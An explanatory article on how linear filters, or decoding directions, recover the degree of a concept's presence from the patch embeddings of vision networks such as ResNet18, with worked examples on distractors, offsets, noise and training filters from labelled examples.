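# Decoding Directions: How Filters Read Concepts from the Latent Codes of Vision Models

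## Latent codes, concepts and directions

A decoding direction, or filter, is a vector used to estimate how strongly a recognisable thing, such as sky or a wheel, is present in some part of an image. Researchers apply it to the internal numbers of a neural network rather than to the pixels. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what trained networks compute and how. An image classifier turns a photograph into a label such as "harbour" through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers can use a filter to check what information those results hold at a given layer, and where in the picture it lies.

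### From an image to a grid of vectors

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer has a set of kernels, which are small blocks of trained weights. A kernel slides across the output of the layer below. At each position, the network multiplies the kernel's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and stores the sum. One kernel produces one grid of numbers, called a channel. A layer with D kernels produces D channels, so each position on the grid has D numbers, one per kernel.

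A convenient example is ResNet18, the smallest of the ImageNet classifiers in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer turns this into a grid of 112 by 112 positions, and later stages shrink the grid to 56, 28, 14 and then 7 positions a side, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer outputs D = 512 numbers at each position of a grid with H = 7 rows and W = 7 columns, or 25,088 numbers in all. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions, and a final linear layer turns the 512 averages into class scores. The architecture fixes D, but H and W depend on the image size. For a 256 by 256 input, *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023) lists an 8 by 8 grid at the same layer, still with 512 channels.

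The output of a layer for one image is the image's latent code at that layer. The D numbers at one position form a patch embedding, written x, so called because the position corresponds loosely to a patch of the image. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this correspondence in an older network trained to recognise scenes. The network's architecture allowed a unit in the last pooling layer to depend on a square of 195 pixels a side. They covered small parts of each image in turn and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. The region that mattered was about 72 pixels across, give or take 20. A reading at one position therefore reflects a region without sharp edges, and neighbouring regions can overlap.

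Some papers don't keep the grid. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) flattens the whole layer into a single vector, which would have 25,088 entries for the last layer of ResNet18. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) averages each channel over the grid in its study of a larger ResNet, which discards location. Patch embeddings keep the location, and the same D weights can be used at every position.

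### Vectors, directions and the inner product

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. It is also an arrow in a space with one axis per number, so a patch embedding from ResNet18 is an arrow in 512 dimensions. A direction is where the arrow points, regardless of its length, so researchers often scale direction vectors to length 1.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, if codes had three numbers instead of 512, a filter w = (0.5, −1, 2) and a patch embedding x = (4, 1, 3) would have the inner product 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. For a different patch, x = (4, 3, 0), the same filter gives 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. The values 7 and −1 are the filter's readings. If w is a filter for "wheel", the larger reading suggests that the first patch contains more of a wheel. Adding a threshold, such as 3, turns the filter into a concept detector, which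 detects a wheel in the first patch but not in the second.

The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart and zero when they are at right angles. Any component of the latent code at right angles to a filter therefore leaves the filter's reading unchanged, and exact readings depend on this.

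In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an image, such as an object, part, material, texture or scene. A concept can be present to different degrees, since a patch may lie wholly inside the sky or include only a strip of it above a roof. The latent factor, α, measures how strongly the concept is present in a patch embedding. Some papers call it the signal value, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls it "strength". It is latent because nobody observes it directly. Annotators can mark which pixels show sky, but the value of α has to come from the network's code.

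### The linear representation hypothesis

A single inner product could hardly recover a latent factor if the network scrambled its information arbitrarily. The assumption that it does not is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that most later work cites: each feature of the input has its own direction in the latent space, and the code is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. For a patch embedding and a set of I concepts this reads

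x ≈ α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α_I s_I

where s₁ is the encoding direction of concept 1 and α₁ is its latent factor in this patch. Suppose that "sky" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "boat" the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and that a patch contains sky to degree 10 and boat to degree 5. Sky contributes (6, 8, 0), boat contributes (0, 3, 4), and the patch embedding is (6, 11, 4). The 11 in the middle mixes both concepts, and nobody could tell from that number alone how much sky the patch holds.

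The sum is only approximate because a patch embedding also contains material that belongs to none of the listed concepts. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, represent this material with two more terms: distractors, which vary from patch to patch regardless of the concepts, and a constant vector, or bias, that all patch embeddings share.

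"Linear" describes only the step from the latent factors to the code, which is a weighted sum. The mapping from pixels to factors can be arbitrarily complex, and Elhage and colleagues expect it to be highly nonlinear. The linear step matters because the next layer begins with inner products, so a kernel can pick up a linearly stored feature immediately, whereas a feature stored in some other form would take several layers to extract.

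In the usual picture, only a few terms of the sum are large for any one input. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of a language model that might build its code for "Paris" out of "France", "capital cities" and "art", but hardly out of "baseball". There may also be more concepts than dimensions. Broden, a collection of annotated images that researchers use to test filters, labels 1,197 concepts, more than twice the 512 numbers in a ResNet18 patch embedding. At most 512 directions in that space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. It causes interference, in which one strongly present concept looks like the faint presence of several others.

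Researchers disagree about what the linear representation hypothesis asserts. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), some take it to mean that each feature has a one-dimensional direction, while others require that codes add when features combine and scale when a feature grows stronger. Researchers also disagree about whether the hypothesis covers all features or only some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the term, compared with two from 2022, and found that most need only the weak version, that some features have linear directions. The strong version, that all features do, has counterexamples in language models. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is definite only if its author names the model, layer, feature and dataset.

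For vision models, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates three properties that often pass under the one name:

- Linear separability: a flat boundary divides the codes of inputs with the concept from the codes of inputs without it.
- Directional representation: the concept corresponds to a consistent direction in the latent space.
- Additive decomposability: adding the vectors of simple concepts yields the code of their combination.

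A concept detector requires only separability, because it consists of a weight vector and a threshold. But describing a concept as a latent factor, whose degree of presence is contained in the code and recovered by a filter, assumes something close to the additive property. Evidence for separability is also much easier to find, and Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) warn in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a successful readout does not by itself establish a linear representation.

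### Reading and writing

Suppose a network labels a photograph as a harbour, and a researcher wonders about the boats in it. A filter shows, patch by patch, where the latent code represents a boat. It doesn't show whether the harbour label depends on boats, since a filter might find every boat in the picture while the prediction depends on the cranes. To test this, the researcher has to shift the patch embeddings the way they would move if they contained more boat, or less, and measure how the harbour score changes. The direction of that shift is the encoding direction, along which the network encodes the concept. It generally differs from the filter because it describes only what boat adds to the code. A filter must respond to boat and be unaffected by the amounts of sky and water in the patch, so the right filter also depends on how the network encodes sky and water.

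Doumanoglou and colleagues call the question about location spatial and the question about the prediction causal. Explaining a single prediction requires both directions, because one has to know how much of a concept each patch contains and how the class score responds to it. The encoding direction is also called the "concept embedding" or "signal direction" in some papers.

### Maps of readings

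A filter has D weights and a patch embedding has D numbers, so a researcher can apply the same filter at every position of the grid. In ResNet18, this gives a 7 by 7 map of how strong the concept is at each position. Thresholding the map gives a binary mask, and enlarging the mask to the size of the photograph shows roughly which region the filter detects.

This operation is a convolution with a 1 by 1 kernel. An ordinary kernel covers several neighbouring positions, often 3 by 3, and all channels at each of them. A 1 by 1 kernel covers a single position, so it only takes the inner product of its D weights with the D numbers there. A set of I filters is therefore a 1 by 1 convolutional layer with I kernels, which turns the H by W by D code into an H by W by I stack of maps. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) apply their concept detectors this way in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis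 Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. Their example is a photograph of a red car, with detectors for car, plane, sky, red and white. On a patch of the car's body, only the detectors for car and red should activate.

ResNet18's final layer computes readings of the same kind. It has one vector of 512 weights for each class, and the class score is the inner product of that vector with the average patch embedding, plus a constant. Taking the inner product with each patch embedding first and then averaging gives the same result, so the score is also the average of a 7 by 7 map of readings, plus that constant.

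The word "filter" can be confusing because much of the literature on convolutional networks uses it for the network's own kernels or the channels they produce. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), a study of how networks encode concepts, uses it that way in its title. A kernel is part of the network, and training sets its weights. In the last layer of ResNet18, a kernel has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. A filter in the sense of a decoding direction has 512 weights, and a researcher obtains it after training without changing the network. The two senses are connected in one special case, where a decoding filter has a 1 in one entry and 0 everywhere else and so returns the value of one channel. Looking at a single channel, or neuron, therefore means reading along one of the D axes of the latent space.

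### From single neurons to pairs of directions

Early work mostly studied single neurons, the axes of the latent space. Researchers collected the images that most activated a neuron and tried to name what the images had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) challenged this practice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by doing the same for random directions. On handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the top images for a random direction appeared to share a theme as clearly as those for a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning resides in the space as a whole. A year later, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found neurons that act as object detectors in a network trained only to label scenes.

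In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared 256 neurons of one layer with annotated concepts, then rotated the axes at random and repeated the comparison. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, even though a rotation loses no information. This is good evidence that neurons are better places to look for concepts than random directions. The experiment did not test directions chosen to match a concept, but Fong and Vedaldi did, by learning weights over all channels. The learned weights beat the best single channel on average, by up to a factor of four for some colours.

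By then, researchers commonly chose directions on purpose. In 2016 Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers, which they called probes, on the layers of finished networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In a 50-layer ResNet, the probes' error in predicting the ImageNet class fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on concepts chosen by the user. Their concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector at right angles to the boundary between examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and random images. They used these vectors to read the code, sorting images by their similarity to a concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. They also used the same vectors to change the code, for instance when testing whether stripes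 matter for "zebra".

The 2023 method of Doumanoglou and colleagues removed the need for labelled examples when learning the detectors, but it still produced only directions for reading concepts. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026) presents a method that learns a filter and an encoding direction together for each concept, from unlabelled images. The paper tests the method on the last convolutional layer of five networks, including ResNet18.

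## How an inner product recovers the degree of a concept's presence

To recover one latent factor from a patch embedding, a filter must respond to its own concept by the right amount and not respond to anything else. Both requirements can be written as equations involving inner products, and when they hold, the filter's reading equals the latent factor exactly.

### One concept and one distractor

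The smallest model that shows how this works has one concept and one distractor:

x = αs + βd

Here s is the concept's encoding direction, α is its latent factor, d is the distractor's direction, and β is the distractor's amount. For a wheel filter, β might be the strength of the sunlight on the patch. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) analysed brain recordings as sums of this kind, and *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks.

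The inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so

w·x = α(w·s) + β(w·d)

If w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, the second term vanishes and the reading is α, whatever β happens to be.

Kindermans and colleagues use the directions s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), for which the filter w = (1, −1) meets both conditions. Take a patch with α = 3 and β = 2. Its embedding is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2), and the filter returns 5 − 2 = 3, the correct value of α. The inner product with s is 5, because the distractor adds 2 to the first number. If the sun comes out and β rises to 4, the embedding becomes (7, 4). The filter still returns 3, but the inner product with s rises to 7.

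The concept doesn't affect the second number, but that number gets a weight of −1 because subtracting it removes the disturbance from the first. Haufe and colleagues give an example with the same arithmetic. One channel of a recording picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves the brain signal.

In two dimensions, only one line is perpendicular to the distractor d, so the filter must lie on that line. The encoding direction s then determines the filter's length and sign. If s were (0.8, −0.6) instead of (1, 0), the exact filter would be about (0.71, −0.71), which is shorter but points the same way as before.

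If a filter doesn't quite meet the second condition, its error grows with the distractor. For example, w = (1, −0.9) gives w·d = 0.1. On the patch with β = 2, this filter returns 3.2 instead of 3, which may not matter. On a patch with β = 20, it returns 5, an error of two thirds of the true value. So a filter can look accurate on ordinary images and fail on those where the distractor is unusually strong.

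The two conditions give only two equations, which can't determine the 512 weights of a filter in a real network such as ResNet18. Many different filters would therefore read the concept exactly, and all of them would give the same output for any embedding that fits the model. Their outputs would differ when an embedding contains something the model leaves out, such as noise.

### Many concepts at once

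Doumanoglou and colleagues extend the model to a whole set of concepts:

x = Sα + Dβ + c

The columns of the matrix S are the encoding directions, and α is now a list with one latent factor per concept. The columns of D, which is a matrix here and not the number of channels, are the distractor directions, and β lists their amounts. Leaving the shared bias c aside for the moment, the filter wᵢ for concept i reads αᵢ exactly if

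- wᵢ·sᵢ = 1,
- wᵢ·sⱼ = 0 for every other concept j, and
- wᵢ·d = 0 for every distractor direction d.

The filter for "wheel" has to cancel the contributions of other concepts, such as "car", just as it cancels distractors. The equations treat both alike, and other concepts differ only in that a researcher may want to read them too. The conditions don't depend on how often concepts occur together, so a filter that meets them will distinguish "wheel" from "car" even though the two often appear in the same photographs. But correlations do cause trouble when a researcher has to estimate the filter from data.

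Encoding directions needn't be perpendicular to one another for exact readings. Suppose that two concepts have the directions s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. The filter for the first concept has to be perpendicular to s₂, and the filter for the second has to be perpendicular to s₁. This gives

w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25)

A patch with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 5 has the embedding (5, 4). The filters return the correct values, 5 − 3 = 2 and 1.25 × 4 = 5. Inner products with the encoding directions would give 5 and 6.2, so the first concept would seem more than twice as strong as it is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the same geometry with the features "cat" and "happy" in a language model. The two encoding directions overlap, but each filter is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both readings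 are exact.

When the code contains as many concepts as dimensions and nothing else, the filters can all be found by inverting a matrix. If the encoding directions are the columns of a square matrix, the filters are the rows of its inverse. Haufe and colleagues use this relation in reverse to recover the encoding directions from a full set of filters. Because the filters come from inverting the whole matrix, each one depends on the other concepts' encoding directions as well as its own. If the second concept did not exist, (1, 0) would work as a filter for the first, since the −0.75 is there only to cancel s₂.

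Adding a third concept with the direction s₃ = (0, 1) makes an exact filter for the first concept impossible. Such a filter would have to be perpendicular to both s₂ and s₃, but those two directions span the plane, so the only candidate is (0, 0), which returns zero for every patch. Keeping w₁ = (1, −0.75) doesn't help, because every unit of the third concept would lower the reading by 0.75. Garg and colleagues call this negative interference. In positive interference, another concept raises the reading.

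The same limit holds in any number of dimensions. If the filters read all I concepts exactly, the table of inner products wᵢ·sⱼ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a table has rank I, which means that none of its rows is a combination of the others. But filters and encoding directions with 512 entries can only produce a table of rank 512 or less. Each independent distractor direction lowers the limit by one, so a ResNet18 layer with 12 of them could support exact readings of at most 500 concepts. With more concepts, at least some readings are approximate, and they remain useful only if few concepts are present in any one patch, as sparse autoencoders assume.

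### The offset and two reference points

Many networks pass a layer's output through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Patch embeddings then have no negative entries, and they cluster around a point away from the origin. The bias c represents this shared displacement. Under the three conditions above, the reading becomes

wᵢ·x = αᵢ + wᵢ·c

The second term, the offset, is the same for every patch but differs between filters. With c = (10, 10), the filter w₁ = (1, −0.75) has an offset of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, while w₂ = (0, 1.25) has an offset of 12.5. The patch with α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 5 now has the embedding (15, 14) and readings of 4.5 and 17.5, but it's impossible to work out from these two readings alone how much of each is offset.

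Subtracting one reading from another removes the problem:

wᵢ·x − wᵢ·x′ = (αᵢ + wᵢ·c) − (αᵢ′ + wᵢ·c) = αᵢ − αᵢ′

Suppose that a second patch has α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1. Its embedding is (11.1, 10.8), and w₁ returns 11.1 − 8.1 = 3. The outputs for the two patches differ by 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, which equals the difference in α₁, 2 − 0.5. A filter thus measures how much more of a concept one patch contains than another. Measuring the concept in a single patch therefore requires a reference point, and Doumanoglou and colleagues propose two.

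One baseline is the average embedding of a collection of patches. Subtracting the filter's reading of this average from its reading of a patch gives αᵢ minus the collection's average αᵢ, and requires no labels. Zero then means that the concept is as present as it is on average in the collection, so the same patch of sky could score below zero among beach photographs and well above zero among kitchens. The subtraction also removes the average contribution of any distractor that the filter fails to cancel, leaving only the distractor's variation around its average as an error.

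Doumanoglou and colleagues used this reference point to check their own filters on artificial data with known latent factors. The embeddings had eight dimensions and contained three concepts, two distractors and a bias of 10 in every entry. Latent factors ranged from 0 to 5. Filters learned without labels recovered them, relative to the average, with a typical (root mean square) error of 0.06. The error rose to 0.31 when the researchers dropped the part of the training objective that pushes each filter towards a right angle with the other concepts' estimated encoding directions. The orthogonality conditions therefore matter in practice, and a learning procedure can come close to meeting them. However, the test was a favourable case because the data followed the model exactly, without further noise, and any two directions were at least 63 degrees apart.

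The other reference point lies on the decision boundary of the concept detector, where the reading equals the detector's threshold b. Start from a patch embedding x and move against the encoding direction until the detector can't decide. The point reached is x − κs, and since w·s = 1, the distance is

κ = w·x − b

A positive κ means that the detector finds the concept, a negative κ means that it doesn't, and the size of κ measures how far the patch is from the boundary. With a threshold of 3.5 for w₁, the two patches above get κ = 1 and κ = −0.5. The offset cancels here too, because the threshold applies to readings that include it. A threshold of 3.5 on the reading corresponds to a latent factor of 1. Zero has a more natural meaning when the reference point is the threshold rather than the average, but that meaning depends on how good the threshold is.

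### Degree without an absolute unit

Even an exact filter recovers α only up to an arbitrary scale. If we double the encoding direction from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and halve the α of every patch, the patch embeddings stay the same. The exact filter changes from (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), and its output for a patch with α = 3 drops to 1.5. No measurement on the embeddings could show which description is right. Haufe and colleagues make the general point that data can't be split uniquely into factors and directions without further assumptions.

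Doumanoglou and colleagues set the scale by convention, giving every encoding direction a length of 1. The latent factor α then measures how far the concept moves the embedding, in the units of that layer's activations. A reading of 3 for "sky" and 2 for "boat" doesn't mean that the patch contains more sky than boat, since the network may encode one concept with larger values than the other. For the same reason, readings from different layers or networks aren't comparable.

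The zero point is just as arbitrary, because adding 1 to every latent factor and subtracting s from the bias c leaves all embeddings unchanged. Latent factors are therefore like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can say that patch A exceeds patch B by twice as much as B exceeds C, but not that A contains twice as much of the concept as B. The sign is also a convention, and researchers choose it so that larger values mean more of the concept.

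None of this changes the order of the patches, as long as the sign is fixed. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether seven image encoders order images along a single direction as people would. They used one embedding per image, not one per patch. For each of seven attributes, such as a person's age or the size of a crowd, they fitted a direction to labelled images by linear regression. They then sorted new images by their inner product with that direction and compared the result with the true order, using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, and changes of scale or offset don't affect it.

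Averaged over the encoders, the correlation was 0.77 and 0.86 on two collections of faces sorted by age, and between 0.73 and 0.87 on three collections of crowds. It was 0.80 for pitch, the up-or-down tilt of a head. The same procedure on untrained networks gave only 0.20 and 0.27 for age, so most of the order comes from training. A small nonlinear network applied to the same embeddings barely improved on the inner product, with 0.78 and 0.88 for age, so for these attributes a single direction captures nearly all the ordering that the network could recover.

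The correlations for other attributes were much lower, at 0.43 for yaw (the angle at which a head turns left or right) and 0.22 for roll (its tilt towards a shoulder). The nonlinear network reached only 0.60 and 0.33, but after the researchers retrained the encoders for the task, the values were 0.97 and 0.86. The photographs therefore show how a head is turned, but the original embeddings don't retain enough of that information. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that embeddings rank images well by an attribute if it varied a lot in the encoder's training images. Their results support using readings to rank images by some attributes, but don't establish that equal steps in a reading correspond to equal steps in age, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the steps.

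### Noise and the length of the filter

Cancelling a distractor generally requires a longer filter, and how much longer depends on the angle θ between s and d. If s and d have length 1, the part of s perpendicular to d has length sin θ. The filter can use only this part, because the rest of s lies along the distractor. A vector of length 1 in that perpendicular direction has an inner product of sin θ with s. Dividing the vector by sin θ raises the inner product to 1, so the shortest exact filter has length 1/sin θ.

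At 90 degrees, the length is 1 and the filter equals s. The length is 1.4 at 45 degrees, the angle in the first example, and 5.8 at 10 degrees. If s and d point the same way, no exact filter exists. The rule still holds with many concepts and distractors, but θ is then the angle between s and the space that the other directions span. A concept can therefore be hard to read even if no single other concept resembles it, because a combination of several may come close.

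The filter's length matters because embeddings also contain noise with no preferred direction. Kindermans and colleagues point out that no filter can cancel this noise. If each entry of the embedding has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the reading has standard deviation σ times the filter's length. An exact filter at 10 degrees thus multiplies the noise by 5.8. This is also a reason to prefer the shortest of the many exact filters that a 512-dimensional layer allows.

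If the noise is strong enough, cancelling the distractor exactly adds more error from noise than it removes from the distractor. The table shows the typical error of a reading when the amount of distractor has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.3. The last column gives the error of the best compromise, a filter that keeps w·s = 1 but cancels only part of the distractor.

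| Angle between s and d | Length of exact filter | Error with exact filter | Error with s as the filter | Error with best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 45° | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 30° | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 10° | 5.8 | 1.73 | 1.03 | 0.90 |

At 45 degrees the exact filter is nearly as accurate as the best possible filter, but at 10 degrees it is worse than not cancelling the distractor at all. Even the best compromise at 10 degrees has an error of 0.90, so filters can barely distinguish patches whose latent factors for the concept differ by less than 0.90.

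Haufe and colleagues describe choosing a filter as a trade-off between amplifying the signal, which favours the encoding direction, and suppressing the rest, which pulls the filter away from that direction. Filters fitted to data are usually a compromise, not the exact solution. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) characterises the filter as the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation, and such a prediction automatically balances leftover interference against amplified noise.

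Garg and colleagues prove that if all encoding directions and filters have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, then each filter nearly coincides with its encoding direction, and different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. A layer whose concept directions are closer together needs longer filters, and its readings are more sensitive to noise.

### From a reading to a yes or no

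To turn a reading into a yes or no, a concept detector subtracts its threshold b and passes the result through the sigmoid function:

y = σ(w·x − b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, not the standard deviation above. It maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reading equal to the threshold gives 0.5, a reading 2 above it gives 0.88, and a reading 2 below it gives 0.12. Rounding at 0.5 turns the output into a yes or no.

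A detector can correctly tell whether a concept is present even when its readings are inaccurate. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) states that, when absent concepts have a latent factor of zero, a working threshold exists if the largest reading among absent concepts is smaller than the smallest reading among present ones. Suppose that present concepts have latent factors of at least 1 and that no reading is off by more than 0.4. Absent concepts then read at most 0.4 and present ones at least 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, even though the reading for a latent factor of 1 may be off by 40%. Errors from interference and noise can add up, so if interference shifts a reading by 0.4 towards the threshold, noise of just over 0.1 in the same direction can cause a mistake.

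Garg and colleagues show that a layer cannot hold many more concepts if its filters only have to detect whether a concept is present, rather than recover its degree. Their lower bound on the number of dimensions also applies to this simpler task.

The yes-or-no decision discards the degree to which the concept is present. A patch entirely inside the sky and a patch that barely passes the threshold both become "yes", while a strip of sky just below the threshold becomes "no". The sigmoid's output before rounding preserves the order of the patches, but it shrinks the differences between high readings. Readings that exceed the threshold by 8 and 12 become 0.9997 and 0.99999, which look the same on a map.

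Training a detector also does not fix the scale of its filter. Multiplying both w and b by 10 makes the sigmoid steeper but does not move any patch across the boundary, so w·s need not be 1. Recovering the latent factors means dividing the detector's readings by w·s, which requires an estimate of the encoding direction.

Detecting a concept well is therefore weak evidence that a filter accurately reads the degree of its presence. In the artificial data of Doumanoglou and colleagues, detectors learned without the orthogonality objective still identified the three true concepts, even though their reading error was five times as large as with it. This is probably because each patch belonged to exactly one concept. A filter that responds negatively to the other two concepts misreads the latent factor, but it also pushes patches without its own concept further below the threshold, which makes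 them easier to distinguish from patches with it.

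## Learning a filter from labelled examples

The conditions for an exact reading involve encoding directions and distractors, which nobody knows in advance for a trained network. But researchers often have images in which people have marked a concept, and they can fit a filter to those images without first working out how the network encodes anything.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer of the network.
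2. Collect positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which don't, and run both through the network up to that layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of codes, and test it on examples held back from training.
4. Keep the classifier's weight vector as the filter w. Most software adds a bias to w·x and answers yes above zero, so the threshold b is that bias with its sign reversed.

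The choice of layer depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues compared the test accuracy of such classifiers across the layers of an image classifier. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, while for objects and people it rose in the later layers.

An example can be a whole image or a single patch. Labelling whole images is quicker, but the code of a whole image also includes the background. To train on patches, researchers need a mask that marks the concept's pixels, which they shrink to the layer's grid so that each patch embedding gets its own label. They also have to decide how much of the concept a patch must contain to count as positive, for example when a patch covers only the edge of a wheel.

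### What the classifiers optimise

Linear classifiers differ in how they penalise mistakes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, list the objectives researchers commonly use for concepts. Let t be 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and let m = t(w·x − b), which is positive when the classifier is right.

- A support vector machine (SVM) minimises the average of max(0, 1 − m), called the hinge loss. Examples with m above 1 cost nothing, so only those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the filter.
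- Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the sigmoid. Every example has some influence.
- Ridge regression minimises the average of (1 − m)². It tries to make w·x − b equal the label, so it also penalises examples that lie far on the correct side.

The table shows what one example costs under each objective.

| m | SVM | Logistic regression | Ridge regression |
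|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong) | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |

All three usually add a penalty on the length of w. In an SVM, a shorter w means a wider gap between the two classes. The lasso, a variant of ridge regression, penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead, which sets many weights to zero.

The penalty is hard to avoid because labelled examples are scarce. With 30 positive and 30 negative examples in 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Infinitely many boundaries then fit equally well, and the penalty selects one of them. A perfect score on the training examples therefore isn't evidence that the network represents the concept.

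### The discriminant formula

Linear discriminant analysis has an explicit solution, which makes it easier to see how training cancels a distractor. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average embeddings of the positive and negative examples. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a table of how much each channel varies among examples with the same label and how pairs of channels vary together. The method assumes that both classes have the same Σ.

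A filter's average readings for the two classes differ by w·(μ₊ − μ₋). Within a class, its readings have the variance wᵀΣw. A good filter makes the first number large compared with the second, so we fix the difference at 1 and minimise the variance. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Σw, must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, μ₊ − μ₋. Up to a scale factor, this gives

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

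With equally many examples in each class, the usual threshold is the filter's reading of the point halfway between the two averages.

In the earlier wheel example, the encoding direction is s = (1, 0) and sunlight is a distractor along d = (1, 1). Suppose that patches with a wheel have α = 3 and the others have α = 0. In both classes, sunlight varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each number contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The class averages differ by (3, 0). Each diagonal entry of Σ is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, and each off-diagonal entry is 1, because sunlight raises both numbers together. The formula then gives a multiple of (1, −0.92), close to the exact filter (1, −1).

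As before, the filter uses the second number only to remove the sunlight from the first. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the filter's weight along directions in which examples with the same label vary a lot. Here the variance is 2.09 along the sunlight direction and 0.09 at right angles to it, so the multiplication raises the weight along the second direction, relative to the first, by a factor of about 23.

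Pahde and colleagues prove, for a two-dimensional model of this kind, that logistic regression and SVMs also favour a weight vector tilted away from the distractor, because the tilt reduces the spread within each class. A filter needs this tilt to read a concept, but Pahde and colleagues treat it as an error because they want to estimate the encoding direction, for which they propose pattern-based CAVs.

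In ridge regression, where the penalty is λ times the squared length of w, the solution points in the same direction as the filter given by the discriminant formula with λ added to every diagonal entry of Σ. The penalty acts like extra noise in every channel. In the wheel example, λ = 1 changes the filter to (1, −0.48), which lets about half of the sunlight into the reading. With a very large λ, the filter points along μ₊ − μ₋ and no longer cancels anything.

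### Distractors that the examples lack

Training can teach a filter to cancel only what varies in the examples. If every picture, with or without a wheel, comes from an overcast day, sunlight does not appear in Σ. The formula then returns a multiple of (1, 0), with a threshold of 1.5. A sunny patch with β = 2 and no wheel has the embedding (2, 2) and a reading of 2, so the detector wrongly reports a wheel. The filter (1, −0.92) would have given a reading of less than 0.2.

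A test on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal this problem, because those photographs lack sunlight too. The filter (1, 0) would be the best choice for that collection, since cancelling a distractor that never occurs only amplifies noise.

The filter does worse if the distractor correlates with the label. If every wheel picture has β = 1 and every other picture has β = 0, the averages differ by (4, 1), and sunlight still doesn't vary within either class. The formula then gives (1, 0.25), which responds even more strongly to a unit of sunlight than to a unit of wheel. But if sunlight also varies within each class, with the same standard deviation of 1 as before, the formula gives (1, −0.87), and most of the response to sunlight cancels. Researchers therefore need examples of wheels in dull light and sunny patches without wheels, but they don't need to balance the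 two sets perfectly.

### Two early procedures

To train a concept activation vector, the user supplies pictures of the concept. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine in some cases. Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images as negative examples. They kept a concept only if its measured influence on a class differed consistently from chance.

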